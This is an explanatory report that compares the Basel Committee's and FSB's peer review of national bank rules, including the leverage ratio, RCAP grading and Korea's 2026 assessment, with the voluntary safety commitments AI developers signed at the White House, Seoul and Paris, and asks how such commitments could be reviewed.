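# Peer review of countries in Basel and review of AI companies' safety commitments

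## Who makes the promise in banking and who makes it in AI

In international finance, peer review means that members of a group assess how well one member has carried out standards the whole group agreed to. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision writes the main international standards for banks and grades its members on how closely their national rules follow them. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates financial regulation across the large economies and also reviews its members, but does not grade them.

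Since 2023, AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have also signed several sets of voluntary commitments about how they will test and control those models. These are public promises that no law required them to make. No official programme like Basel's grades each company on what it promised. Anyone who wants to build one must first account for the fact that these promises come from companies, whereas Basel reviews countries.

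### Two bodies without legal power

The Basel Committee has existed since 1974. Its secretariat is in Basel at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which is owned by central banks. The Committee's *Organisation and governance* lists 45 member institutions from 28 jurisdictions, meaning countries or other territories with their own bank rules. Hong Kong has a seat, and so does the European Union, alongside eight of its member states, though the Committee treats the EU as one jurisdiction in its assessments. The United States has four members. Every member is a central bank or a supervisor, and no commercial banks are included. A supervisor is a national authority that examines individual banks and can compel them to act.

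The FSB has a broader membership than the Basel Committee. Leaders of the G20, the group of large economies, set it up in 2009 to replace a smaller forum that the G7 had founded ten years earlier. According to the FSB's *Organisational Structure and Governance*, its plenary has 59 representatives from 25 jurisdictions, including officials from finance ministries and securities regulators. Another 14 come from international institutions, such as the International Monetary Fund, and from standard-setting bodies, including the Basel Committee.

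Neither the Basel Committee nor the Financial Stability Board (FSB) can give binding orders. Under the Basel Committee's *Charter*, its decisions have no legal force, and it relies on its members' commitments to put the standards into domestic rules by an agreed date and to undergo reviews of whether they did. The book chapter *Basel Committee on Banking Supervision in the Postcrisis International Governance* explains that agreements among the members are not a source of law, because the charter is not a treaty and the Committee has no legal personality. The FSB is a legal entity, a non-profit association in Switzerland, but article 23 of its *Charter of the Financial Stability Board* (2012) rules out any legal rights or obligations. Its members also commit to implement international standards and to accept periodic peer review, which the FSB's *Peer Reviews* page describes as a condition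 of membership.

The Basel Committee wants delegates senior enough to commit their institutions. A central bank governor can commit the central bank but not a parliament, and in many jurisdictions only a legislature can make the rule that a standard calls for. Until it does, the standard remains a promise between agencies. The Committee does decide by consensus, which helps reviewers because a member under assessment has little ground to object that outsiders set the standard.

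### The 3% leverage ratio, from Basel to a bank

The minimum leverage ratio shows how such a promise reaches a bank. The Basel Committee's *LEV20 Calculation*, a chapter of its rulebook, gives the definition:

leverage ratio = Tier 1 capital ÷ exposure measure

Tier 1 capital is mostly shareholders' money and retained profit, which can absorb losses while the bank keeps running. The exposure measure adds up the bank's ordinary assets, derivatives, lending and borrowing against securities, and off-balance-sheet items such as credit lines that customers have not yet drawn. The leverage ratio does not depend on how safe the assets look, unlike other capital rules, which let a bank hold less capital against assets that look safe. The Committee intends it as a simple backstop in case the risk estimates are wrong. The minimum is 3%, so a bank with exposures of €200 billion needs at least €6 billion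 of Tier 1 capital. The bank must meet the minimum at all times, although it normally calculates the ratio only at the end of each quarter.

At this point no bank has an obligation. In the EU the obligation comes from Regulation 575/2013, which the Bundesbank's *Leverage Ratio* page identifies as the legal basis for the leverage ratio requirement. EU legislators gave alignment with the revised Basel standard as a reason for adding the requirement, in a recital that EU Monitor reproduces. The largest banks face a higher requirement. In the Bundesbank's example, a bank with a 2% capital surcharge for global importance must meet a leverage requirement of 4%.

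The PRA Rulebook's *Minimum Leverage Ratio*, from the British bank regulator, contains Britain's own version of the rule, dated January 2022. It sets the minimum at 3.25% and requires at least three quarters of that to be common equity, the kind of capital that best absorbs losses. The Basel minimum is 3%, and members may go further. The British rule is not necessarily stricter, though, because Britain leaves some deposits at central banks out of the exposure measure, which a reviewer who compared only the two percentages would miss.

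The bank then has to comply, and a supervisor has to check that it does. Banks in the EU report their leverage figures to the national authorities. The 105 banks that the European Central Bank (ECB) supervises directly had an average leverage ratio of 5.9% in mid-2025, well above the 3% minimum, according to the Banque de France's *ECB keeps capital requirements broadly stable 2026 amid persisting global challenges*. In its 2025 review, the ECB still judged that 14 banks ran an elevated risk of excessive leverage, and it gave them a legally binding requirement on top of the minimum.

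The central bank that made the promise in Basel is a different party from the bank that must hold the capital. The promise can fail because a jurisdiction writes a weak rule or because a bank breaks a good one. The Committee looks for weak rules through its Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP), which compares domestic regulations with the agreed minimums, according to a Basel Committee press release (2025). Supervisors are responsible for catching banks that break the rules.

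### What AI developers have signed

In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) agreed to eight voluntary commitments at the White House. Eight more, including Cohere, IBM and Nvidia, joined that September. The companies promised internal and external red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find dangerous behaviour. They also promised to share safety information, to guard the weights of unreleased models (the learned numbers that make a model work), to encourage outsiders to report flaws, to help users recognise AI-generated sound and images, to publish what their models can and cannot do, to research risks to society, and to apply AI to large social problems. Under these commitments outsiders test models, but nobody is responsible for checking whether the companies keep their promises.

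The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and Korean governments announced at the Seoul summit in May 2024, repeat those eight practices almost item for item and go much further. AGORA's copy, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), lists the first 16 signatories. They include all seven of the original White House companies, as well as Cohere and IBM. The newcomers were xAI, the French firm Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics and Naver from Korea, Zhipu.ai from China, and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute. More had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

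The main commitment in the Seoul text is for each company to publish a safety framework, its own document on severe risks, before the next summit, in France. In it the company must set thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable, explain how it chose them, and describe how it will keep risks below them and what it will do when a model reaches one. If no safeguard can keep the risk under the threshold, the company commits not to develop or deploy the model. This is a serious promise, but it depends entirely on the threshold, which the company sets. The company should take input from "trusted actors", such as its home government, as appropriate. It may define the threshold by what the model can do, by an estimate of risk, by the safeguards in place or by where the model will run. It may also change its approach later if it says so publicly and gives reasons.

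In banking terms, each bank would choose its own minimum ratio, decide what counts as capital, and publish the result. The signatories justified this approach by citing the evolving state of the science, and in May 2024 nobody had an agreed way to measure, for example, how much a model helps someone who wants to make a pathogen. But this makes a reviewer's job harder, because two companies can both honour the Seoul text with thresholds that no one can compare.

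The Seoul commitments require less outside checking than they first appear to. Companies should consider the results of external evaluations "as appropriate". They promise public transparency, except where it would increase risk or disclose sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit. They should share the withheld details with trusted actors, again as appropriate. Paragraph VIII comes closest to a review. It requires each company to explain "how, if at all" outsiders take part in assessing its models' risks, the adequacy of its framework and its adherence to that framework, but a company can comply by stating that outsiders take no part.

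Unlike both earlier texts, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, signed on 9 November 2026, has governments and companies as signatories to the same document. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies. Five of the companies were among the first to sign at Seoul (OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Cohere), and the other five are Hugging Face, Synthesia, Sakana AI, Domyn and Black Forest Labs. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) also listed Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, but omitted Sakana AI. The declaration was open to new endorsements, which explains the added states but not the missing company. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reported that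 Google and Meta, which had signed at Seoul, did not sign in Paris, and neither did the United States or China.

Developers who signed in Paris commit to disclose the capabilities, limits and known risks of their models and to be able to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use. They also commit to support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators, but only where appropriate, in proportion to the risk, and consistent with existing arrangements. A company could read that as a promise to carry on as before. Stanciuc noted that there are no shared risk limits and reported that the French safety group CeSIA complained that the text lacks effective enforcement.

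Another passage is stronger and much closer to Basel. The signatories jointly commit to strict compliance with safety standards that competent national authorities have established or recognised, under those authorities' oversight and with independent third-party evaluation. This outlines a chain from standard to regulator to firm, but most of it has yet to be established, because the declaration names no standard or authority, and the home government of Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI did not sign. The published versions also differ on verification. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the French government's version, includes it among the areas that need urgent results, as does the Dutch version, but the Canadian version of the same sentence omits it.

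### Three questions for a review

In all three AI texts, the company that signs is the one whose conduct matters. The advantage is that the promise can take effect without a parliament acting, so a developer could start keeping it the next day. The drawback is that often no regulator has the power to demand figures from the company and impose requirements on it, as the ECB does with banks. The EU and California now have laws that partly fill this gap. Elsewhere, the company often writes the rule, is bound by it, and is the main source of evidence about whether it complied.

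A review of either kind of promise can ask three separate questions, and the answers can differ.

| Question | Leverage ratio | Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Was a rule or policy written? | Does the jurisdiction have a binding minimum? | Has the company published a safety framework? |
| Does it match the standard? | Is the minimum at least 3%, with capital and exposures measured as Basel defines them? | Does the framework contain the thresholds, safeguards and procedures that the company agreed to set out? |
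| Is it followed? | Do banks hold the capital, and does the supervisor act when one falls short? | Did the company run the tests, and did it hold a model back when a threshold required it? |

The Basel Committee's charter has much the same division in its aim of "timely, consistent and effective" implementation.

An outsider can usually find out in an afternoon whether a policy exists. Checking it against the standard takes more expertise, but this is feasible for bank rules because the law and the Basel text are both public, and the Basel text is detailed enough to define what counts as an exposure. Under the Seoul commitments, a reviewer can check that a company has set a threshold and explained it. But the commitments contain no common level for comparison, so a reviewer who wants to judge whether the threshold is strict enough has to use a standard from elsewhere.

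To check whether a company follows its framework, a reviewer needs to know which tests the company ran, which version of the model it tested, and who decided to release the model. Published documents show this only as far as the company chooses to report it. A Basel assessment can concentrate on a country's rules because a supervisor with legal powers is watching the banks. A review of AI developers that copied only this part of the Basel method would grade the frameworks, but in many cases nobody would check whether the developers followed them.

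## How the Basel Committee assesses and grades a country's bank rules

The Basel Committee has run RCAP, its programme for assessing bank rules, since 2012, and all its members take part. In one part, members report their own progress so the Committee can see who has adopted each standard on time. In the other, officials from several members compare one jurisdiction's bank rules with the Basel text and grade how well they match.

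The Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP) Handbook for jurisdictional assessments* (2025) sets out the procedure for the graded assessments. The Committee revised the handbook for a new round covering two standards, the leverage ratio and the revised rules on risk-weighted assets, according to its web page *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2025). Risk-weighted assets are a bank's assets with the riskier ones counted more heavily. Banks divide their capital by risk-weighted assets to get the main Basel capital ratios, so a country that counts these assets leniently lets its banks hold less capital.

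### A year from start to publication

A typical assessment starts about twelve months before publication, with roughly three months each for preparation, assessment and review. The Committee's Secretariat sends the jurisdiction a self-assessment form slightly before that. The table summarizes the Committee's illustrative timetable.

| Months before publication | Step |
|---|---|
| 14–12 | The Secretariat prepares the self-assessment form and gives it to the jurisdiction |
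| 12–9 | The Secretary General selects a Team Leader |
| 9 | The Team Leader and the Secretariat set up an Assessment Team and a separate Review Team |
| 9–6 | The Team Leader and the jurisdiction agree the scope, and the jurisdiction returns its self-assessment |
| 6–4 | Assessors compare the rules with the Basel text and share preliminary findings |
| 4–3 | The jurisdiction sends more data, and the team drafts a report with provisional grades |
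| 3–2.5 | The jurisdiction comments on the draft, and the cut-off date passes |
| 2.5–1.5 | The team revises the draft, and the Review Team examines it |
| 1–0.5 | The Team Leader completes the report, and the Secretariat submits it to the Committee |
| 0 | The Committee publishes the report |

The jurisdiction assesses itself first. It starts collecting data from its banks and explains which laws, regulations and guidelines put the standard into effect and how they rank in its legal system. This explanation saves the assessors a long search through unfamiliar law. They risk little by starting from the jurisdiction's own account, because they can check it against the rules.

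A jurisdiction sees its provisional grades three to three and a half months before publication. It then has up to a month before the cut-off date, after which rule changes no longer count. Authorities that dislike a grade have an incentive to correct the rule by then, because doing so can still improve the grade. They probably need to start when the preliminary findings arrive, since few countries can amend a bank regulation in a month. The amendment must be final by the cut-off date, but banks can have a short transition, in principle no more than six months, before it applies to them.

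A jurisdiction that cannot finish changing its rules by the cut-off date may ask for an extension. The Team Leader considers whether the late change would be legally binding, whether it would make a material difference to the safety of banks, and whether local circumstances justify waiting. An extension should ordinarily last no longer than a quarter. Without an extension, a change made after the cut-off date does not affect the published findings and has to wait for the follow-up process.

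### Choosing the assessors and the scope

The Team Leader is typically a member of the Committee or an official of similar rank. The Secretariat consults the Team Leader and selects the assessors from a roster of experts at member and observer institutions. It looks for assessors who together know every part of the standard, come from different regions and, where possible, include someone who can check translations. A leverage ratio team typically has a leader and four assessors, who cover several jurisdictions at once. For risk-weighted assets, a leader and six assessors typically work on a single jurisdiction. All members have to contribute resources, so the Committee does not depend on the assessed jurisdiction to pay for the assessors.

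Before the work starts, the Team Leader and the jurisdiction agree on a scoping note that sets out the parts of the standard under review, the timetable and the sample of banks the team will use to measure effects. Where the Basel text leaves a choice to national discretion, the report describes the country's choice but the team does not grade it. A team reviewing the leverage ratio does not examine how the country defines capital, the ratio's numerator, because the Committee assessed those definitions between 2012 and 2016. The new report must still refer readers to any relevant deviations in the earlier one.

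The sampled banks should normally hold at least 60% of the assets of all banks subject to the standard, as measured by the leverage ratio's exposure measure. In principle the sample covers internationally active banks, because the Basel standards focus on them, but the team can add banks that matter mainly domestically. The sample should also represent the various types of bank in the country. Because the jurisdiction helps choose the sample, it may favour banks that a known gap barely affects. The Secretariat can recommend a different selection to avoid this bias.

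### Two assessors for each part of the standard

Assessors go through the standard line by line, with two assigned to each part. The first compares the domestic rules with the Basel text and separates provisions that clearly comply from those that are stricter and those that may be weaker. The first assessor then lists anything not clearly compliant as a possible deviation. The second reviews the list and considers which items to remove, for example where a rule is worded differently but achieves the same outcome.

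This "four-eyes" arrangement catches wrongly reported weaknesses more reliably than missed ones, because the second assessor normally does not reread the whole domestic regulation. If the first assessor overlooks a weakness, it will probably go unnoticed unless it comes up in a meeting, the final review or a later assessment.

The Committee wants assessors to give more weight to substance than to form. They first compare the wording of a country's rules with the Basel text, because a small change can have a large effect, and then ask whether any difference would lead to a substantially different result in practice. A country can arrange its rulebook as it likes, as long as the substance of each Basel provision exists "somewhere in the domestic regulation".

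A country's rules have to be binding. Key elements of a standard belong in laws and regulations, and only clarifications can go into guidance. A less formal document can count if it is public, banks and supervisors treat it as binding, a court would generally uphold it, and breaking it has the same practical consequences as breaking a law. Assessors can start reviewing a draft rule, but the rule has to be final by the cut-off date.

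The team sends its list to the jurisdiction with requests for clarification and data. It then discusses the findings with the regulators, online or on a visit. It may also speak to the finance ministry, rating agencies, accountants and banks, and it can meet the banks without their regulators. Those meetings help the team judge the effect of a deviation where it has no data, but they should not turn into discussions of individual banks.

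### How much a deviation matters

When grading, assessors weigh each deviation by its materiality, meaning how much it matters in practice. They look first at how it affects the ratios that the sample banks report. They also consider whether it could weaken financial stability and whether it tilts the "level playing field" by letting the country's banks operate with less capital than their foreign competitors.

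The effect of some deviations can be quantified. If a country leaves a type of loan out of the exposure measure, its banks can recalculate their ratios with those loans included, and the difference is the effect of the deviation. The figures have to assume that the domestic rule is fully in force, so that a temporary phase-in does not distort them. If banks cannot supply direct figures, the team looks for a proxy, such as the size of the affected asset class or the number of banks in that line of business.

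Other deviations have no obvious numerical measure, such as weak rules on who inside a bank must approve its risk models, or public disclosure requirements weaker than Basel's. The team assesses these using expert judgement. It considers how many and what kinds of banks the gap affects, whether a provision is missing entirely or only in part, and the consequences for risk management and for investors' ability to judge a bank.

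Assessors also have to judge whether there is a reasonable chance that a deviation will become significant within three years, under what realistic conditions, and how large the effect could be. For example, a gap in the treatment of a certain derivative may be harmless now because the country's banks hardly trade it, but could become serious if they trade it more. Assessors should lean towards caution, and they cannot assume that a planned law will solve the problem, because it might never pass.

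The assessment team explains in its report why a domestic rule differs from Basel, but a good reason does not improve the grade. The team also records whether the leverage ratio or the risk-weighted ratio is the tighter limit for the sample banks, but it cannot treat a deviation from one as harmless just because the other is currently tighter. This is sensible for the leverage ratio, which the Committee intends as a backstop and which may have no visible effect until the risk-weighted rule fails.

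### From deviations to a grade

The team gives a grade to each component of the standard and then an overall grade. Both use the same four-step scale.

| Grade | Combined impact of deviations on financial stability or the level playing field |
|---|---|
| Compliant | None, or no deviations found |
| Largely compliant | Limited |
| Partially non-compliant | Significant |
| Non-compliant | Severe, or the country has not adopted the standard |

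The Basel Committee attaches no figures to "limited", "significant" or "severe", so a fall of half a percentage point in bank ratios does not automatically lead to a particular grade. Two careful teams could therefore disagree about the same evidence. The Committee openly accepts this, and compares assessments with earlier ones to keep the grades consistent. It tells assessors to use common sense and to explain in the report where they have departed from the usual method.

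For each component, the team first adds up the effects of the quantifiable deviations and proposes a grade. It then considers the deviations it cannot quantify, which can lower the grade but not raise it. If the calculations suggest "largely compliant", for example, weak disclosure rules could lower the grade to "partially non-compliant". Finally, the team checks the result against the definition of the grade.

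The overall grade is decided in much the same way, except that it should be no more than one notch above the worst component grade. A country with one partially non-compliant component should therefore get "largely compliant" at best. Without this limit, good grades on several easy components could hide a serious failure in another. The Committee calls the limit a "soft expectation", and a team may depart from it after considering the broader context.

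Adding up deviations one at a time can miss some effects. The new rules on risk-weighted assets include an output floor, which limits how far a bank can lower its requirement by using its own risk models. Suppose a bank's models give risk-weighted assets of 80 and the country's standard method gives 100. The floor is 72.5% of the standard figure, or 72.5, so it has no effect because 80 is already higher.

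Suppose the country's standard method has two deviations, and that correcting either one would raise the standard figure from 100 to 108. The floor would rise to 78.3, still below 80, so each deviation looks harmless on its own. But correcting both would raise the standard figure to 116 and the floor to 84.1, and the bank's risk-weighted assets would go up by about 5%. Assessors therefore have to calculate the effect of correcting all the deviations together when they decide the overall grade.

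Stricter rules in one area do not make up for weaker rules in another. Britain's leverage rule, for example, sets a 3.25% minimum but excludes some central bank deposits from the exposure measure. If assessors judged the exclusion to be a deviation, they could not offset it with the extra quarter of a percentage point above the Basel minimum. The Committee reasons that each Basel requirement is a minimum, so a country may exceed any of them but has agreed to meet them all.

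*ABA Viewpoint* (2025), published in the American Bankers Association's *ABA Banking Journal*, called on the Committee to "recognize outcomes, not just check boxes". The criticism has some merit, because a country whose banks are very well capitalised can receive a lower grade than one whose banks hold less capital but whose rules match the Basel standards more closely. But if assessors could offset one rule against another, they would have to decide how much extra capital makes up for, say, a missing disclosure rule. Outsiders would find that decision much harder to check than whether each minimum is met.

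If a jurisdiction has not published final rules for all the relevant components by a set date, the Committee grades it "non-compliant" by default. Without this default, a jurisdiction could avoid a bad grade for years by not finishing its rules. The date was 1 January 2026 for the leverage ratio and is 1 January 2028 for risk-weighted assets. Once the jurisdiction publishes its rules, the Committee changes the grade to "to be determined" until a team has completed the assessment.

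If a country publishes its rules on time but gives banks a longer transition than Basel allows, it does not get the default grade. The team treats the longer transition as a deviation and measures its effect as of the same date.

In October 2025 the Committee renamed its third grade from "materially non-compliant" to "partially non-compliant" to make the order of the grades clearer (Basel Committee, 2025). The old name could easily sound worse than "non-compliant", which is the bottom grade. The new name may suggest a minor gap, although the grade means that deviations have a significant impact. The press release for each assessment must now also state where the overall grade stands on the scale, for example that "largely compliant" is one notch below the top.

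### Who checks the assessors

The jurisdiction can respond to the draft in a separate section of the report, and the assessors should be ready to explain how they handled the major comments. But the Basel Committee says the report "should not become a matter of negotiation". The findings are the assessors' own, and both the findings and the grades stay confidential until the Committee has approved them.

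The draft then goes to a Review Team, typically three or four people, including a senior member of the Secretariat. Its members must be independent of both the jurisdiction and the assessors. They focus on the most important findings and give an opinion on whether the grades are proportionate to the deviations and consistent with previous assessments. Because the grades have no numerical thresholds, comparing them with previous assessments is the main protection against one team grading more harshly than another.

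The Policy and Standards Group, the working group responsible for the assessment method, also receives the draft, but without the grades. It discusses the report only if the method or the meaning of the Basel text is in dispute. The Committee decided in 2012 and 2014 to withhold the grades at this stage, presumably to keep a technical discussion from turning into bargaining over the result.

The jurisdiction or either team can escalate a disagreement to the Peer Review Board, which consists of the Committee's chair, the two heads of the Policy and Standards Group and the Secretary General. If more than one of them has an actual or potential conflict of interest, the Committee sets up a different board, generally made up of members with no link to the jurisdiction.

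The full Committee approves the report by consensus. The assessed member may comment at the meeting but takes no part in the decision, so it cannot veto its own grade. If members cannot reach full consensus at the meeting, the report records the minority view in a footnote. This keeps other members from hiding a disagreement by softening the text. They could still soften it before the meeting, and readers of the published report would have no way of knowing.

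### Korea's leverage ratio assessment

The first six leverage ratio assessments covered Australia, Canada, Japan, Korea, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. They began in the last quarter of 2025, and the results came out in October 2026. Korea received the highest grade, according to *"한국 은행들 국제기준 완벽히 맞췄다"…단순기본자본비율 평가서 최고등급 획득* (박, 2026), an article in the Korean newspaper Financial News.

One team covered all six jurisdictions. Its leader came from the Hong Kong Monetary Authority and its four assessors from the central banks of Brazil, India, Spain and Sweden. Korea's bank supervisor, the Financial Supervisory Service, carried out the self-assessment and then explained its position during the team's written and on-site work. It also amended its detailed rules where necessary during the assessment. Korea's grade therefore applies to its rules at the end of the assessment, which may be better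 than the ones it started with.

The team found a remaining deviation in the treatment of unconfirmed letters of credit. A letter of credit is a bank's promise to pay a seller on behalf of a buyer, often in foreign trade. The bank has not yet lent any money, so only a share of the promised amount, set by the conversion factor, counts as exposure. Korea's factor for unconfirmed letters is 20%, while Basel requires 50%. The lower factor makes the exposure measure smaller and the leverage ratio higher than under Basel.

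박 does not give the measured effect on Korean banks' ratios, but invented figures show how the calculation works. Take a bank with €10 billion of Tier 1 capital and €200 billion of exposures under the Korean rule, including €2 billion of these letters counted at 20%:

- Under the Korean rule the letters add €0.4 billion to exposures, and the leverage ratio is 10 ÷ 200 = 5.000%.
- Under the Basel rule they add €1 billion, so exposures rise to €200.6 billion and the ratio falls to 10 ÷ 200.6 = 4.985%.

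The deviation raises this bank's ratio by about 0.015 percentage points. The bank would need about €13.6 billion of such letters, nearly 7% of its exposures, for the difference to reach 0.1 percentage points. An assessor would then ask whether banks could plausibly build up that much of this business within three years, for example during an export boom.

The assessors judged Korea's deviation not material, and it did not affect the grade. Korea was graded "compliant" overall and on three components: definitions and calculation, exposure measurement, and disclosure. The Committee's method has a fourth component, the extra requirement for globally important banks. 박 reports no grade for it, probably because no Korean bank is in that category and a team can mark a component as not applicable.

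The 2026 assessment of Korea's leverage ratio left out the definition of capital, so the top grade is not an approval of the whole ratio. In 2016 the Committee had graded Korea's capital rules only "largely compliant".

The Korean press gave few details about the other five jurisdictions. *은행 과도한 빚 막는 한국의 자본규제가 국제 평가서 최고 등급 받았다* (이, 2026) ranked Korea above the United Kingdom and Canada, which means neither was "compliant" overall. Neither article gives those two countries' exact grades, or any grade for Australia, Japan or Switzerland. The Committee publishes a separate report on each jurisdiction.

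Assessors in a peer review are only partly independent. As the rules require, none of the team's five officials came from a jurisdiction under assessment. But all five came from jurisdictions that will face the same leverage ratio assessment by mid-2028, Spain and Sweden as part of the EU's. If they are strict about a minor deviation, they set a precedent that will apply to their own countries. That could make them lenient, but it could equally make them careful. The Committee cannot remove this tension without using outsiders, and the Review Team also consists largely of peers.

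The United Kingdom had already received two grades in December 2025, when the Committee completed a round of assessments begun in 2018. One covered the net stable funding ratio, which requires banks to rely on dependable sources of funding. The other covered the large exposures framework, which limits how much a bank can have at stake with a single client or group. Crowdfund Insider reported in *Basel Committee Finds United Kingdom Largely Compliant with Net Stable Funding Ratio* (2025) that the country was "largely compliant" with both. Korea had done slightly better a year earlier, with "compliant" on funding and "largely compliant" on large exposures.

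### Follow-up, and a grade that fell

After approval, the Committee publishes the report with the jurisdiction's response. The annexes cover the materiality assessment, any corrections the jurisdiction made during the assessment, and any issues that a later team should revisit. These issues should generally be deviations that are material or could become material. If the rules have not changed, the later team need not repeat the line-by-line comparison, but it must reconsider how much the old deviations matter.

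A grade can therefore fall even if the rules stay the same, because a gap that once seemed harmless may become important as banks change their business. Assessors can also find in a follow-up that a country's first grade was too generous. Mexico received "compliant" in 2015 for the liquidity coverage ratio, which requires banks to hold enough easily sold assets to survive a month of stress. The Asian Banker reported that a follow-up assessment lowered this grade to "largely compliant". The Basel Committee (2026) dates the follow-up to December 2023, more than eight years after the original grade.

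A country that wants a better grade sooner can change its rules and ask for a revision. The Secretariat checks the new rules against the standard and recommends a grade. If the Committee agrees, it publishes an updated report next to the original. This is quicker and cheaper than a new assessment, but a new team of peers need not review the changes. A country that changes nothing has no duty to report anything, so until a later team arrives, the published grade is the main pressure on it to change.

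Sometimes a country and its assessors disagree because the Basel text is unclear. They can leave the point out of the assessment and refer it to the Committee, which may clarify or amend the standard. The Committee's answer does not change grades it has already published. This is fair to the country, but an old grade can then depend on a question that the assessors never settled.

### The schedule to 2030

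According to the Basel Committee's *RCAP Jurisdictional assessments* (2025), its members account for 90% of the world's banking assets. A full round consists of 20 assessments, counting the EU as one jurisdiction. The current timetable has 19 because it leaves out Russia, whose reported progress has not changed since September 2021.

The dates below come from the Basel Committee's *RCAP assessment schedule for member jurisdictions* (2025). The Committee's online version had the same dates in November 2026.

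| Expected publication | Leverage ratio | Risk-weighted assets |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2026 | Australia, Canada, Japan, Korea, Switzerland, United Kingdom | Hong Kong |
| Second quarter of 2027 | China, European Union, Indonesia, United States | |
| Fourth quarter of 2027 | Argentina, Brazil, India, South Africa, Türkiye | Japan, Korea, Singapore |
| Second quarter of 2028 | Hong Kong, Mexico, Saudi Arabia, Singapore | Saudi Arabia |
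| Fourth quarter of 2028 | | Australia, Canada, Indonesia, United Kingdom |
| Second quarter of 2029 | | European Union, Switzerland, United States |
| Fourth quarter of 2029 | | Argentina, Brazil, China, India |
| Second quarter of 2030 | | Mexico, South Africa, Türkiye |

The assessments are slow. Members agreed to apply the final Basel III standards, the package that followed the 2008 financial crisis, from 1 January 2023, with some elements phased in over five years. The last grades for risk-weighted assets will come more than seven years after that date. Part of the delay comes from the members, because an assessment team cannot grade a rule that does not yet exist. By the end of September 2026, only three quarters of members had published all the rules in the package, according to the Basel Committee.

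In the self-reporting half of the programme, the Committee publishes a dashboard with colour codes that show how far each member has got with each standard. Readers can use it to find out whether a country has a rule in force long before a team examines the rule's content, but the information comes from the country itself.

### What assessors do not check

Even a "compliant" grade covers only the rules. If a regulation matches the standard, the Basel Committee says assessors are "not expected to verify the actual implementation by banks". They collect figures from banks only to measure the effect of a deviation, and a country whose rules match Basel does not have to provide any. A bank there could miscalculate its leverage ratio every quarter without affecting the country's grade.

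The assessors do not judge whether the national supervisor is competent or willing to act. The International Monetary Fund and the World Bank examine supervision in a separate programme, as part of a wider review of a country's financial system.

In occasional thematic assessments under RCAP, the Committee studies whether banks in different countries calculate comparable ratios for comparable risks. But it believes it cannot do this for the revised risk-weighted assets until members have fully implemented the new rules, and by September 2026 only 47% of members had finished putting the final Basel III standards into effect.

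## FSB reviews, the effects of country reviews, and who checks each bank

The FSB has reviewed its members since 2010. Its reviews cover investment funds, derivatives and crypto-assets as well as banks, and end in recommendations. A country review examines one or two topics in a single jurisdiction, while a thematic review examines one topic across all members. The FSB (2017) sets out the procedure for both in its *Handbook for FSB Peer Reviews*.

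| | Country review | Thematic review |
|---|---|---|
| Planned frequency | About three a year, so each jurisdiction's turn comes roughly every eight years | One or two a year |
| Typical team, without FSB staff | 3–5 people | 7–8 people |
| Full-time work for each expert | 5–6 weeks, spread over 6–9 months | 6–8 weeks, spread over 9–12 months |
| Length of the main report | About 15 pages | Up to about 25 pages |

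When a topic belongs to a single standard-setting body that runs a comparable review, that body leads the review. The FSB therefore does not need to repeat the Basel Committee's line-by-line comparison of bank rules.

### From the choice of topic to the published report

The Standing Committee on Standards Implementation, a group of FSB members, runs the programme and chooses the topics. For a country review, it gives priority to reforms that have known gaps and that no other body is watching closely. It can also follow up recommendations that the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank made when they last examined the country's financial system. FSB staff consult the jurisdiction about the scope, but the committee decides. A review covers only a small part of a country's rules, so a favourable report is not evidence about the rest.

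The standing committee's chair then picks a team from experts nominated by members. The team's leader sits on the FSB's plenary or has a similar rank. Each expert's home authority pays the expert's costs, because the FSB has no independent funding. The FSB generally does not use consultants for country reviews.

Most of the evidence in an FSB review comes from a questionnaire, which the jurisdiction has two months to answer. The review team can also ask for laws, data and any self-assessments, and it consults the IMF. In a country review, the team makes a short visit, but it needs the jurisdiction's agreement to meet banks or other market participants. For a thematic review, the FSB asks the public for comments and sometimes sends firms a separate questionnaire.

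National authorities collect any confidential information about firms and pass it on. They name the firms only if the review requires it, and in some countries they must first get the firm's consent. The reviewers sign a confidentiality agreement that still binds them after the review ends.

FSB staff lead the drafting of the report. Where appropriate, it distinguishes weak results caused by a lack of capacity or a legal obstacle from those caused by unwillingness. This is useful because a regulator waiting for parliament needs a different recommendation from one that has decided not to act. The jurisdiction can correct factual errors and add a short response.

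The draft goes to the standing committee, where the reviewed jurisdiction speaks first and explains how it will respond to the recommendations. Other members then question the findings. The plenary gives final approval by consensus, but under the FSB's definition of consensus, no single jurisdiction can block a decision that a clear majority supports. A jurisdiction that disagrees can state its view in the report. It may also ask the plenary to delete highly market-sensitive information, such as a weakness in its banks that could start a panic, but political embarrassment is not a valid reason for deletion.

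### Country reviews do not give grades

The FSB says its country reviews "will not conduct assessments or assign assessment grades". It reasons that the IMF and the World Bank already have a process for grading countries against standards, so its own reviews should concentrate on progress and on what to do next.

The FSB's own language adds to the confusion. On 9 October 2026, the FSB published its thematic review of public backstop funding, the government or central bank money available when a failing bank cannot raise enough elsewhere. The press release was headlined "FSB report assesses jurisdictions on public sector backstops". Bailey's *FSB Chair’s letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* (2026) followed three days later, as part of the regular reporting through which the FSB answers to the G20.

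Because the FSB doesn't grade countries, it can review areas where no international standard exists yet, and it can examine both whether a country has adopted a policy and whether the policy works. But without grades, outsiders have no simple way to see whether a country has improved. For example, a government could carry out four minor recommendations, ignore the fifth and most important one, and truthfully report that it had completed most of them.

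One to two years after a country review, the jurisdiction sends the standing committee a short note on its progress. If the jurisdiction lags, the FSB can apply pressure in stages. Its chair can write a letter, the plenary can discuss the matter with the jurisdiction, and the FSB can publish its concerns on its website.

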